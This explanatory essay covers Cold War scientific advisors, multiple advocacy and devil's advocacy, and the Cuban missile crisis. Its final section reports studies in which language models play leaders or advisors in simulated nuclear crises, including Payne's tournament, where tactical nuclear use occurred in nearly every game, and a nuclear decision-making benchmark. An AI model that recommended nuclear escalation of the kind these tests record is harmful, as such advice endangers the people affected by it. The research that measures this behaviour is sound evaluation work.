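A doctorate lowered an official's predicted hawkishness in Jost and colleagues' model, and the physicists who advised presidents during the Cold War often argued against new weapons. They opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, favored a ban on nuclear tests in 1958 and resisted missile defenses for more than a decade. But other physicists of equal standing supported the bomb, the tests and the defenses, so scientific training alone can't explain the advice.

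### The hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion, and in 1949 nobody knew whether a hydrogen bomb would work. After the first Soviet atomic test that August, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that made American nuclear weapons, asked a panel of outside experts whether to begin an all-out program to build one. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime Los Alamos laboratory, chaired the panel. Its members included the physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi and the president of Harvard, James Conant.

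The General Advisory Committee (1949) reported on October 30 that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. All eight members present agreed that the government should not make that effort. They expected the bomb to be hundreds of times more powerful than existing ones, with no upper limit on its power, and thought no one could use it without killing huge numbers of civilians. Six members, the majority, acknowledged that the Soviets might build one but thought an American program would not deter them. If the Soviets ever used such a bomb, the majority argued, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. The other two members, Fermi and Rabi, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing" and wanted to invite other countries to join the United States in a pledge to renounce it. They thought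 existing instruments would probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

The committee advised restraint on one weapon but was hawkish about others. In the same report, the committee asked for urgent studies of how to produce more bomb material and for more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield.

President Truman decided in January 1950 to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb. The commission had sent him a memorandum that cited the committee's advice, but Rigden (2007), in *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik*, writes that Truman asked the scientists no questions. Truman had wanted nothing more to do with Oppenheimer since a meeting in 1945, when Oppenheimer told him he felt guilty about the atomic bomb. Edward Teller, a physicist who had worked on the idea of a hydrogen bomb for years, and Lewis Strauss, a member of the commission, pressed for the program.

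The United States tested its first hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable bomb three years later. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, York later judged the committee's advice basically correct. But the Soviets had started work before Truman decided, and Andrei Sakharov, who helped design their bomb, later wrote that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. This undermines the hope of a mutual pledge more than the majority's argument, which depended on atomic bombs being enough to deter an attack.

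Oppenheimer later had to defend the report at a 1954 hearing on whether he could be trusted with secrets. In testimony reprinted in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he admitted that the statement he had signed opposed the whole program, not just a crash effort. The commission withdrew his security clearance. The hearing also covered his honesty and past associations with communists, but other advisors could still see that opposing a weapon was risky.

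### Eisenhower's scientists

Truman created a Science Advisory Committee in 1951 and never consulted it. On October 15, 1957, eleven days after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, President Eisenhower invited its members to his office. Rabi, who now chaired the committee, urged him to appoint a science advisor. The two had been friends since Eisenhower was president of Columbia University, where Rabi taught. Within weeks Eisenhower appointed James Killian, the president of MIT, and moved the committee into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee. George Kistiakowsky, a chemist, succeeded Killian in 1959.

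Eisenhower heard different advice about nuclear tests once science advisors had direct access to him. In June 1955 he discussed a test ban with Strauss, Teller and the physicist Ernest Lawrence, and all three opposed it. Teller said that ending tests would be "a crime against humanity." In early 1958 a group led by the physicist Hans Bethe, with members from the Pentagon, the CIA and the Atomic Energy Commission, studied the question and reported to the National Security Council that a practical system could detect all Soviet and Chinese tests except some small ones underground. Killian's committee then endorsed in principle an end to testing, with one dissenting vote.

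Its main argument was that a ban would leave the United States technically ahead for at least several years, a lead it "could not otherwise" maintain. In a summary of its first eighteen months, the President's Science Advisory Committee (1959) also listed its recommendations for vigorous work on solid-fuel missiles, faster construction of a missile warning system and better detection of submarines. It had doubted that an effective missile defense was near, and had found that nobody could yet build the nuclear-powered aircraft the Air Force wanted. Historian Zuoyue Wang calls this attitude "technological skepticism" in *Living in the shadow of Sputnik* (2007). It made the committee critical of weapons that would not work but gave it no reason to oppose effective ones.

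Killian, the scientist most closely associated with Eisenhower's restraint, had earlier recommended a buildup. In February 1955 a panel he led for Eisenhower warned of the danger of a surprise attack and urged the government to give long-range missiles top priority. Eisenhower followed this advice that September. The panel's intelligence group, under Edwin Land of Polaroid, promoted the U-2 spy plane, whose photographs later gave Eisenhower reason to doubt the missile gap. Killian's early support for a buildup and his later support for restraint may both have been right.

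### The test ban and the earthquakes

Small underground explosions and small earthquakes make similar seismic signals, so monitoring a test ban required a way to tell them apart. Eisenhower wanted scientists to settle the technical questions before diplomats met. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that experts couldn't solve political problems, but agreed to a conference in Geneva in July and August 1958. The American delegation consisted of Lawrence, who opposed a ban; Robert Bacher, who supported one; and James Fisk, the neutral chairman.

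The Geneva experts agreed that a worldwide network of 170 to 180 control posts would work, but they had data from only one underground explosion. In October 1958 the United States carried out more, and the results showed that small tests were harder to identify than the experts had thought. Killian's committee released this finding in January 1959, although it hurt the case for the treaty the committee favored.

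Soviet and American scientists met again late in 1959 and disagreed about how strong a seismic signal an explosion produces. The Americans put its magnitude at M = 3.65 + log Y, where Y is the yield in kilotons. The Soviets left out some of the data and got M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y. The formulas agree at about 45 kilotons, but at 1 kiloton the American magnitude is 3.65 and the Soviet one 4.2. Weaker signals are easier to confuse with earthquakes. About 25,000 earthquakes a year would be at least as strong as a 1-kiloton test by the American formula, but only 3,000 by the Soviet one.

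Barth (1998), in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, found from the transcripts that every scientist's position matched his nationality. He saw no evidence that either government had ordered its scientists to slant the data. Bethe, who wanted a ban, even defended a new theory that a tester could make an explosion look 300 times smaller by setting it off in a large cavern. That speaks well for his honesty, but the episode counts against the idea that contact between scientists or knowledge of the facts is enough to produce agreement.

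After the Cuban missile crisis, both governments settled for a partial test ban. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, but not the underground tests that the scientists had argued about. Teller still testified against it, while the Joint Chiefs accepted it on condition that underground testing continue vigorously. The treaty cut radioactive fallout, but both countries went on developing new warheads.

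### Missile defense

The science advisors also opposed systems for shooting down incoming missiles. In 1960 Kennedy criticized Eisenhower for not deploying one, but after he became president, his science advisors persuaded him to wait, according to Primack and von Hippel's *Advice and Dissent* (1974). In 1965 the Army proposed a defense against the missiles that China was expected to build. A panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee, led by the physicist Marvin Goldberger, warned that the system would push the Soviets to add missiles and decoys. But the panel was not dovish toward China, and it pointed out that the United States could destroy China's few missiles in a "preemptive disarming attack," according to Burr's *Missile Defense Thirty Years Ago* (2000).

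By 1967 the Joint Chiefs, leading senators and Richard Nixon, who was preparing to run for president, were pressing President Johnson to deploy an antiballistic missile system. Defense Secretary McNamara arranged for Johnson to meet every current and former presidential science advisor and head of Pentagon research. Six of the seven opposed deployment, and the exception was John Foster, the head of Pentagon research at the time. Johnson was not persuaded, and in September McNamara announced a light system called Sentinel, meant to defend against China. He cited all seven scientists as opponents of a heavier defense against the Soviets, but did not mention that six of them also opposed the system he was announcing.

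Some of the losing advisors then took their case to Congress and the public. The Army's choice of sites near cities helped them, because residents did not want nuclear-armed interceptors nearby. In March 1969 President Nixon renamed the system Safeguard and moved most of it away from cities to protect missile silos. Bethe, Killian, Kistiakowsky and York testified that the system would be easy for an attacker to get past and could start a new arms race. Even Bell Laboratories, which had helped design the system, thought its radars could not tell warheads from decoys.

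Nixon's officials claimed scientific support they did not have. Deputy Secretary of Defense David Packard told senators that he had consulted the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky. Panofsky testified that they had met by accident at an airport and talked for about half an hour, and he called the Safeguard deployment unwise. In 1970 Foster said that a panel of scientists, some of them critics, had found the equipment would do the job. Two members, Goldberger and Sidney Drell, denied this. When the Pentagon released the panel's report, it showed that the panel had thought a more cost-effective system was possible for defending the silos, the main job Nixon had given Safeguard.

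Opponents of the system also slanted their case. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science advisor and a leading critic, told Time in *The ABM* that both sides lacked vital data, so they picked plausible numbers and used them "to make whatever point serves our purpose." Teller and the Nobel-winning physicist Eugene Wigner supported Safeguard as a step toward defending the whole population. The critics had a good technical case against the system Nixon proposed, but whether the country should ever want a missile defense is not only a technical question.

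In August 1969 the Senate approved Safeguard by a single vote. Congress soon limited funding to a few sites at missile bases. In May 1972 Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each country to two sites, later reduced to one. Congress shut down the only American site within a few years.

The scientists can claim part of the credit, because their testimony helped turn Congress against Safeguard. But Nixon's aides argued that a working program would strengthen their hand in the arms talks, and they may have been right. In early 1967 the Soviets rejected the idea that missile defenses were destabilizing, but in mid-1968, after Johnson's government had announced Sentinel, they agreed to discuss limits on such defenses. That was a year before the Senate voted on Safeguard, so Safeguard can't explain why they agreed to talk, though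 it may have affected the terms they accepted.

By then the science committee had little influence on Nixon. He consulted it about Safeguard only after announcing his decision. When its panel criticized the system again in early 1970, national security advisor Henry Kissinger wrote in the margin, "we must get PSAC [the committee] out of strategy." Nixon abolished the committee in 1973. His official explanation was that other agencies could now do the work, but a White House file at the Ford Library, *Science and Technology Policy*, records that the science office "often became his critic."

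### Why the advice leaned toward restraint, and when it mattered

The political scientist Emanuel Adler (1992) argues in *The emergence of cooperation* that these advisors succeeded because they shared a set of ideas. He calls American arms-control experts an "epistemic community," a network of specialists with common beliefs about causes and effects. No two nuclear-armed rivals had fought a nuclear war, so leaders' expectations of one depended on theories the experts supplied. One theory held that defenses could make war more likely, because a country that felt protected might strike first. In 1969 the Soviet negotiator Vladimir Semenov made this argument about missile defenses. American scientists had been making it to Soviet colleagues for years at the Pugwash conferences, private meetings of scientists from both blocs.

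That timing fits Adler's account, but the Soviets could also have concluded on their own that they might lose a race in missile defenses. Adler describes the community as several factions united mainly against common rivals, and he holds that its ideas could spread only after politicians selected them. Wildavsky (1969), in *The Politics of ABM*, observed that supporters of missile defense had usually believed in deterrence and now attacked it, while opponents who used to doubt deterrence now defended it. For many people in the debate, the theory followed from the position they had already taken, which weakens the case that ideas were the cause.

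Presidents' preferences explain when the advice had an effect much better than they explain the advice itself. Eisenhower's advisors may have favored restraint partly because he picked people who agreed with him. He chose Rabi's group over Teller's, and he had been considering a test ban for more than two years before he appointed Killian. But Truman rejected the advice of Oppenheimer's committee, and nearly all of Nixon's science committee opposed Safeguard, which he supported.

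| Episode | Scientists' access to the president | What the president wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | On paper only | A response to the Soviet bomb | Truman overruled them |
| Test ban, 1958–59 | Regular meetings with Eisenhower | A test ban | Negotiations, but no treaty |
| Test ban, 1963 | Close ties between Kennedy and Wiesner | A test ban | A treaty that allowed underground tests |
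| Missile defense, 1967 | One meeting with Johnson | Protection from attack in the 1968 campaign | Johnson overruled them |
| Missile defense, 1969–72 | Almost none before the decision | A defense, and leverage in arms talks | Congress cut the system and a treaty limited it |

Scientists' access to Eisenhower helped him pursue a nuclear test ban against the advice of the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission, but the scientists who met Johnson gained nothing from their access. They succeeded on missile defense without a sympathetic president because Congress controlled the funding and was willing to hear them.

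Scientists' independence from a weapon's sponsors seems to have affected their advice. York and Foster had similar careers at the Livermore weapons laboratory and the Pentagon, but York opposed missile defense after leaving the Pentagon, whereas Foster defended it while serving there. With only two men to compare, their beliefs could explain the difference just as well as their jobs. Teller was outside the armed services and still favored almost every new weapon, though he had helped found Livermore, whose work depended on new designs and tests.

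Technical knowledge helped mainly on narrow questions, such as whether a radar could tell a warhead from decoys. On those questions the skeptics often had the better case, and contractors or Pentagon analysts sometimes privately agreed. Technical knowledge did not settle whether to build a hydrogen bomb that would probably work. The scientists who opposed the bomb did so mostly because of what it would do to civilians and because they thought the country could be safe without it.

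## Multiple advocacy, devil's advocates and the Cuban missile crisis

Truman asked no questions of the scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb before he overruled them, and Johnson's circle discounted George Ball's objections because it saw him as its official critic. In 1972 the political scientist Alexander George proposed multiple advocacy, a procedure meant to give unwelcome advice a fairer hearing. Advisors with different views argue before the decision-maker on equal terms, and someone manages the debate to keep it balanced.

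George (1972), in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, gave the president three tasks. He must make sure that every serious option has an advocate, compensate for differences in advocates' resources, and correct breakdowns in the process before they affect his choice. These resources include information, staff, bargaining skill and access to the president. The procedure takes time and needs a neutral manager, or "custodian," usually the national security advisor.

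Agencies argue in ordinary bureaucratic bargaining too, but nobody makes sure that the weaker side is heard or that the question reaches the president. The Nixon administration's review of biological weapons shows the difference. Only the Army really wanted them, but neither the secretary of state nor the secretary of defense was willing to accept the political damage from recommending a change. I. M. Destler, whom George cites, credits a formal White House study with helping lead Nixon to renounce the weapons.

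### Assigned dissent and real dissent

A devil's advocate argues against a group's preferred option because someone has assigned them the role, while a real dissenter believes the argument. The name comes from the Catholic Church, which used to appoint an official to argue against each proposed saint.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether a dissenter's sincerity matters when the arguments are identical. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. They saw arguments attributed to several other people, which the researchers had written in advance. Two of these people shared the participant's preference for a low award. Another either agreed or argued for a high award, and the dissenter was presented either as sincere or as playing devil's advocate at the experimenter's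 request. When participants listed their thoughts afterward, those who had faced a devil's advocate mainly listed ways to support their original view.

People might have assumed that the devil's advocate did not believe the argument. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) therefore varied what participants knew about the role-player's own opinion. Some knew that the role-player agreed with the assigned position, some knew that the role-player disagreed with it, and some did not know. Judged by the number and quality of the solutions people proposed, real dissent worked better than all three kinds of devil's advocacy. Even someone who agreed with the assigned argument was less useful than someone who raised it unprompted, so the assignment itself seems to weaken the effect. That matters to anyone who plans to give the role to a junior official or an AI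 system. According to Varol (2018), groups with an appointed devil's advocate differ little in original thinking from groups with no dissenter.

Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. But her experiments measured how widely people thought, not how well they decided. Real dissent also has no fixed political direction, since the dissenter in a dovish group would be a hawk.

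Assigned roles may still be better than nothing when everyone agrees, and how a group uses them matters. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Some used a devil's advocate, while others debated a plan against a counterplan. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer. Both methods relied on assigned roles, so the experiment can't show whether either works as well as real disagreement.

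### Changes after the Bay of Pigs

In April 1961 about 1,400 Cuban exiles, trained by the CIA, landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro, whose forces defeated them within three days. Kennedy had approved the plan after hearing little serious opposition. He then changed how he took advice, according to Irving Janis and Kennedy's special counsel, Theodore Sorensen. He had Sorensen and Robert Kennedy, his brother and attorney general, question every proposal. He wanted officials to speak as generalists instead of defending their departments, brought in outsiders, and stayed away from some meetings so that people would talk freely. George thought generalists were useful because their ignorance lets them ask questions that would never occur to experts, who often have a tacit agreement not to challenge one another.

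Two of George's students assessed Kennedy's handling of the Bay of Pigs and the missile crisis against a psychologist's nine principles for leading a problem-solving group. They found that he broke most of the principles in 1961 and followed them in 1962, but they made these judgments knowing how both episodes had ended.

### From air strike to blockade

Kennedy learned on October 16, 1962, that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He gathered advisors who became known as ExComm, the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, and secretly taped many of their meetings. Welch and Blight, in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, value the tapes for their candor, because nobody else knew about the taping except possibly Robert Kennedy. The evidence for two important meetings, at the State Department on October 19 and at the White House on October 20,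 comes from written notes.

The advisors discussed an air strike on the missiles alone, a wider air attack, an invasion, a naval blockade, and a trade for the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy. According to Naftali and Zelikow's *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, by the end of the first morning the Pentagon was to study a quick air strike, possibly followed by an invasion. Kennedy said that day that the United States would certainly take out the missiles.

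By the night of October 18, President Kennedy was leaning toward a blockade. The Joint Chiefs disagreed, and on the morning of October 19 they decided to recommend a surprise attack on a wide range of targets, according to the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 19*. Other advisors met at the State Department that morning, where national security advisor McGeorge Bundy said he now doubted that a blockade was enough. He argued that a blockade would not remove the missiles, while an air strike would do so quickly.

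Teaching American History's *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962) reproduces a State Department lawyer's account of what followed. Secretary of State Dean Rusk said the group's duty was to give the president fully worked-out alternatives, so the advisors split into a team for each plan and then criticized each other's work. They spent about two hours on the blockade and little more than half an hour on the air strike. Deputy Attorney General Nicholas Katzenbach visited the air-strike team, possibly as a devil's advocate, but the main disagreement was real.

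The table compares the positions advisors took early in the State Department meeting with their positions the next afternoon, as recorded in JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962). It leaves out advisors whose preference is unclear, such as Ball, who was wavering on October 19.

| Position | October 19 | October 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Air strike first | Bundy, Taylor, Acheson, Dillon, McCone | Bundy, Taylor |
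| Blockade, then a strike soon afterward if the missiles stayed | – | Robert Kennedy, Dillon, McCone, Thompson |
| Blockade, with any strike left for later | McNamara, Robert Kennedy | McNamara, Rusk, Gilpatric, Sorensen, Stevenson |

General Maxwell Taylor chaired the Joint Chiefs, Douglas Dillon was secretary of the treasury, John McCone directed the CIA, and Adlai Stevenson was ambassador to the United Nations. The air strike lost three supporters on October 20 because former secretary of state Dean Acheson did not attend and Dillon and McCone changed position, though not completely. The minutes of that day also list Dillon and McCone as supporters of the air-strike plan "with minor variations," before describing their proposals to blockade Cuba and attack after 72 hours.

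The argument that probably mattered most was that an air strike could still follow a failed blockade. On the morning of October 19, Taylor said that choosing a blockade meant giving up the strike, because the missiles would soon be operational. By late afternoon, McNamara and others from the Pentagon were saying that the strike could come later, so advisors who wanted force no longer had to oppose the blockade to get it.

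McNamara also warned that an air strike would destroy at best two-thirds of the missiles. Sixteen were already operational, so about five would survive. If each of the five had a 10 percent chance of being fired, independently of the others, the chance of at least one launch would be about 41 percent. Taylor thought leaving the missiles in Cuba was the greater risk.

Kennedy chose the blockade but ordered preparations for a strike on the missiles. On October 21 he asked for opinions again. Robert Kennedy called an air strike "a Pearl Harbor type of attack" that could lead to nuclear war, according to Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis*. McCone agreed with Robert Kennedy but wanted both a strike and an invasion ready. President Kennedy announced the blockade on October 22.

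### The missiles in Turkey

On October 26 Khrushchev wrote privately that he would withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he publicly demanded that the Americans also remove their missiles from Turkey. Kennedy thought that many people would find this trade reasonable. The *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts* show that most of his advisors resisted it, arguing that it could badly damage NATO. Rusk wanted to keep Turkey separate from Cuba. The same day, a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, which increased the pressure for an attack.

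That evening Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. According to *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry*, Kennedy said the president saw no insurmountable difficulty in withdrawing the Jupiter missiles from Turkey, but could not announce it because NATO had formally approved them and a unilateral decision would tear the alliance apart. Khrushchev agreed on October 28 to remove the Soviet missiles from Cuba, and the Jupiters left Turkey the following spring.

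Kennedy was less isolated that evening than he had been that afternoon. In a 1988 book, Bundy recalled that a small group met in the Oval Office before Robert Kennedy left, that Rusk suggested the private assurance, and that the others quickly agreed. They kept it secret from the rest of ExComm.

Secrecy also distorted accounts of the crisis. The official story was that Kennedy had cleverly accepted Khrushchev's first letter and ignored the second. The historian Sheldon Stern, who listened to the tapes, writes in a History News Network article that this story was invented to hide the agreement on Turkey. Kennedy misled former president Eisenhower about the agreement too. When Janis and George presented the crisis as a model of good deliberation in 1972, they relied largely on participants' memoirs that left out the bargain.

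### Whether the argument or the president decided

The strongest evidence that open argument changed the outcome comes from the first five days of the crisis. Almost everyone, including Kennedy, favored an air strike at first, but by October 20 only Bundy and Taylor among those at the table still clearly wanted to start with one. The advisors also changed the blockade plan in response to criticism, and some changed their positions.

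But Kennedy had already indicated his preference before the teams began work. *Handwritten notes of meeting made by McCone, October 19* records that the president had made a "tentative decision" for a limited blockade. Stern argues in another History News Network article that Kennedy met the Joint Chiefs that morning to tell them his decision, not to consult them. Bundy and Robert Kennedy each mentioned that they had just spoken with the president, so the others had reason to guess what the president wanted while they argued. Support for the blockade could partly have been obedience, as in Johnson's meetings on Vietnam in July 1965.

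Argument probably mattered early in the crisis, and the president's judgment mattered later. Kennedy changed his mind between October 16 and October 18, most likely because of objections to the air strike. But on October 27, most of the group argued against the trade that he thought reasonable. If he had followed the majority, his remaining options would have been a blockade that could not remove the missiles and an air strike that might start a war.

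The group was also never balanced across the range of options. Robert Kennedy called doing nothing "unthinkable," and nobody in the meetings of October 19 and 20 argued for leaving the missiles in place. Only McNamara and Stevenson spoke strongly for offering concessions, and President Kennedy sharply rejected Stevenson's proposal to give up the American base at Guantanamo. Multiple advocacy moved the group away from the most dangerous option but did not make it dovish, since a blockade is itself a use of force.

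Later evidence supports the advisors who feared an air strike. On October 20 they thought there were 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet personnel in Cuba and did not know whether nuclear warheads had arrived. Soviet sources later revealed about 42,000 troops, and warheads for both the missiles and short-range battlefield weapons. An American attack would have killed many more Soviets than Kennedy or his advisors expected, and an invasion force could have faced nuclear weapons. The peaceful outcome is weaker evidence for Kennedy's choice, because Khrushchev might also have backed down after an air strike. Bernstein, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, adds that the documents do not show what Kennedy would have done if Khrushchev had refused to retreat.

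### Objections to multiple advocacy

Debate takes time, and delay can favor one side. Roger Hilsman, a State Department official under Kennedy, thought this kind of debate suitable only when circumstances "make no demand for speed." George agreed that crises strain multiple advocacy but thought presidents needed it most then. Kennedy had almost a week to deliberate because the press had not yet published the story. Meanwhile, more missiles became operational, which made an air strike riskier each day, so a long debate helped the advocates of a blockade regardless of the merits of their case.

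The custodian's role is also hard to fill. Destler (1972) objected in *Multiple Advocacy* that George had defined the role carefully without explaining how its holder would get enough power to perform it. George's example under Eisenhower, Robert Cutler, seems to have had far less influence than the role required. Bundy had the influence, but he led the air-strike team in October 1962, so he could hardly act as a neutral manager.

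Advocates are rarely equal, either. Sorensen observed that a president who chooses between conflicting advice also chooses between conflicting advisors, and will be slow to overrule a cabinet officer whose prestige is at stake. As the president's brother, Robert Kennedy had an advantage that no procedure could remove. Acheson praised the formal debates of the Truman years, when the president relied on him, and disliked ExComm, where he had less influence.

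The procedure also can't supply views that no advisor holds. In *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*, Moens studied four issues from President Carter's first two years, including arms control and the fall of the Shah of Iran. He found that the strategy did not produce multiple options when the advisors broadly agreed, and that the national security advisor could then help by joining the debate. He recommended that presidents appoint people with a reasonable range of opinions.

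Even a vigorous debate can rest on poor information. George thought advocacy worked unusually well in 1954, when Eisenhower decided not to intervene to save the French at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam, although none of the participants had an adequate analysis of the situation. A 2002 review, *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making*, concluded that practices associated with multiple advocacy had helped uncover avoidable errors, but that governments had applied them so unevenly that they were hard to evaluate.

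### The leader's experience

Saunders (2017), in *No Substitute for Experience*, considers George's balance unrealistic because it neglects the politics around advisors. In her account, a leader's knowledge of foreign policy affects how carefully advisors work, whether they feel free to define the problem themselves, and whether the leader is in a position to listen to a powerful dissenter.

She tests this by comparing the two Iraq wars, in which many of the same people advised two presidents from the same family. George H. W. Bush had directed the CIA and served as ambassador to the United Nations and envoy to China. In October 1990 his defense secretary, Dick Cheney, questioned the military's plan for attacking Iraqi forces, judged it too risky, and made sure Bush understood the dangers. Bush and his national security advisor asked many questions and reached a similar conclusion. Early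 the next year Bush stopped the war without trying to occupy Baghdad.

His son George W. Bush had almost no foreign policy experience. Shortly before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, he asked how the military would govern the country afterward. The commander replied that there would be "lord mayors" in the major cities and towns, which seemed to satisfy him. Secretary of State Colin Powell, the most prominent skeptic, had little influence beyond persuading Bush to involve the United Nations. Cheney, now vice president, gave an aggressive speech in August 2002 that reportedly displeased Bush, who told his national security advisor to raise the matter with Cheney rather than doing so himself. A president who avoids such confrontations can't easily manage a debate among his advisors.

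The comparison is useful because the two cases have so much in common, but by 2003 the September 11 attacks had made leaving Saddam Hussein in power seem more dangerous. The younger Bush also shared his advisors' dislike of nation building, so a better debate might not have changed his mind. But experience can stifle debate too. One scholar Saunders cites thought the elder Bush's expertise may have intimidated people who disagreed with him, and Powell complained that the inner circle was too collegial for real argument. Saunders thinks groupthink fits 1991 better than 2003.

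Presidents can also learn in office. By 2007, when the younger Bush decided to send more troops to Iraq, he was questioning his advisors, consulting outside experts and overruling powerful officials. Saunders counts Kennedy among the presidents with enough experience to keep the main foreign policy role for themselves, but he had the same background at the Bay of Pigs as in the missile crisis. By October 1962 he had spent eighteen more months in office, and the Bay of Pigs had taught him to distrust confident advice.

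## What language models advise in simulated crises

Since 2024, several teams have put language models through invented crises, either as national leaders or as advisors to them. Researchers can rerun these crises to see whether a model gives the same advice twice, which is impossible with Kennedy's advisors in October 1962. The results range from nuclear attacks in almost every game to nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of answers. The tests at both ends of that range included OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

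### The first tests

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 Chat. In each simulation, models ran eight fictional nations with different identities and histories, starting from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated at first, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). Peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), and violent or nuclear actions were rare outliers. In a 2024 policy brief for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, the team reported that the most escalatory model was the only one without preference training based on human ratings. One model is too few to show that the missing training was the cause.

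Max Lamparth and colleagues added a human comparison the same year. They gave teams drawn from 107 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options, and had models simulate the teams' responses. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when the scenario changed.

### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had three newer models play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. The models were GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games in all. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next move and announced an intention. Each then chose one of 30 actions without seeing the rival's choice, and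 the action did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The player who took the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, the kind meant for military targets on the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent). The exception was a game GPT-5.2 played against itself. It lasted the full 40 turns, and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Claude used tactical weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent.

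All-out nuclear war was rare, occurring three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action, and the simulation's accident rule, which occasionally replaced a move with a more violent one, escalated it to all-out war. The online critique *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* takes its title from this two-to-one count.

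Eight of the 30 actions were concessions or withdrawals, and no model picked any of them in about 650 choices. The mildest action any model took was returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times. Payne calls this "somewhat alarming," but the rules explain much of it. The scoring did not count lives, and giving ground moved a player closer to defeat, so a losing player gained nothing by conceding. The scoring also gave a threat to destroy cities its full effect only after one side had used a tactical weapon, which rewarded using one.

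Deadlines changed how GPT-5.2 played. Against the other two models, it lost all four games without a deadline but won six of the eight with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Claude won all six of its games against the other models when there was no deadline, but only two of six when there was.

The deadline games had more frightening stories. In one, Payne told the models that the side that hesitated faced total annihilation and that success required decisive nuclear action. In another, defeat meant the end of the government and the nation's independence. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) better isolates the deadline's effect, because the researchers changed only one feature of a simple game at a time.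 With no known end, 65 percent of the games ended in war, and letting the players communicate cut that share to 42.5 percent. When the researchers told four models that the game would last exactly ten rounds, all 80 games ended in war. People also have a textbook reason to stop cooperating when they know which round is last, since nobody can retaliate afterward, so this result doesn't show that models handle deadlines worse than people do.

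Nuclear threats usually did not make the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of all nuclear-level actions, including signals and threats, and after 18 percent of those at the level of tactical use. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) and Payne's blog post *Shall we play a game?* (2026) give the 25 percent figure for nuclear use, which makes nuclear attacks look slightly more effective than they were.

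### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

In the largest test so far, published in August 2026 as *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues asked eight models to recommend a course of action to a government. The team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers. Two specialists with doctorates in international relations wrote 151 scenarios based on published research about real crises and arms control. The team then put different countries in the decision-maker's role and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in shuffled order, for a total of 380,560 answers.

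| Subject | Scenarios | Options | What the models chose | Prompts on which all five runs agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | 76 | No escalation; threat or use of conventional force; threat or use of nuclear force | A nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model | 43% |
| Arms control | 25 | Cooperate or not | Refusal to cooperate in 41% to 72% | 65% |
| Non-proliferation | 25 | No, moderate or strong intervention against another state's nuclear program | Moderate intervention in most answers from every model; strong intervention in 9% at most | 63% |
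| Proliferation | 25 | Seek nuclear weapons or not | Not seeking them in 99% to 100% | 99% |

When models answered escalation prompts with a nuclear option, it was almost always a threat. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in 2 percent or more of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

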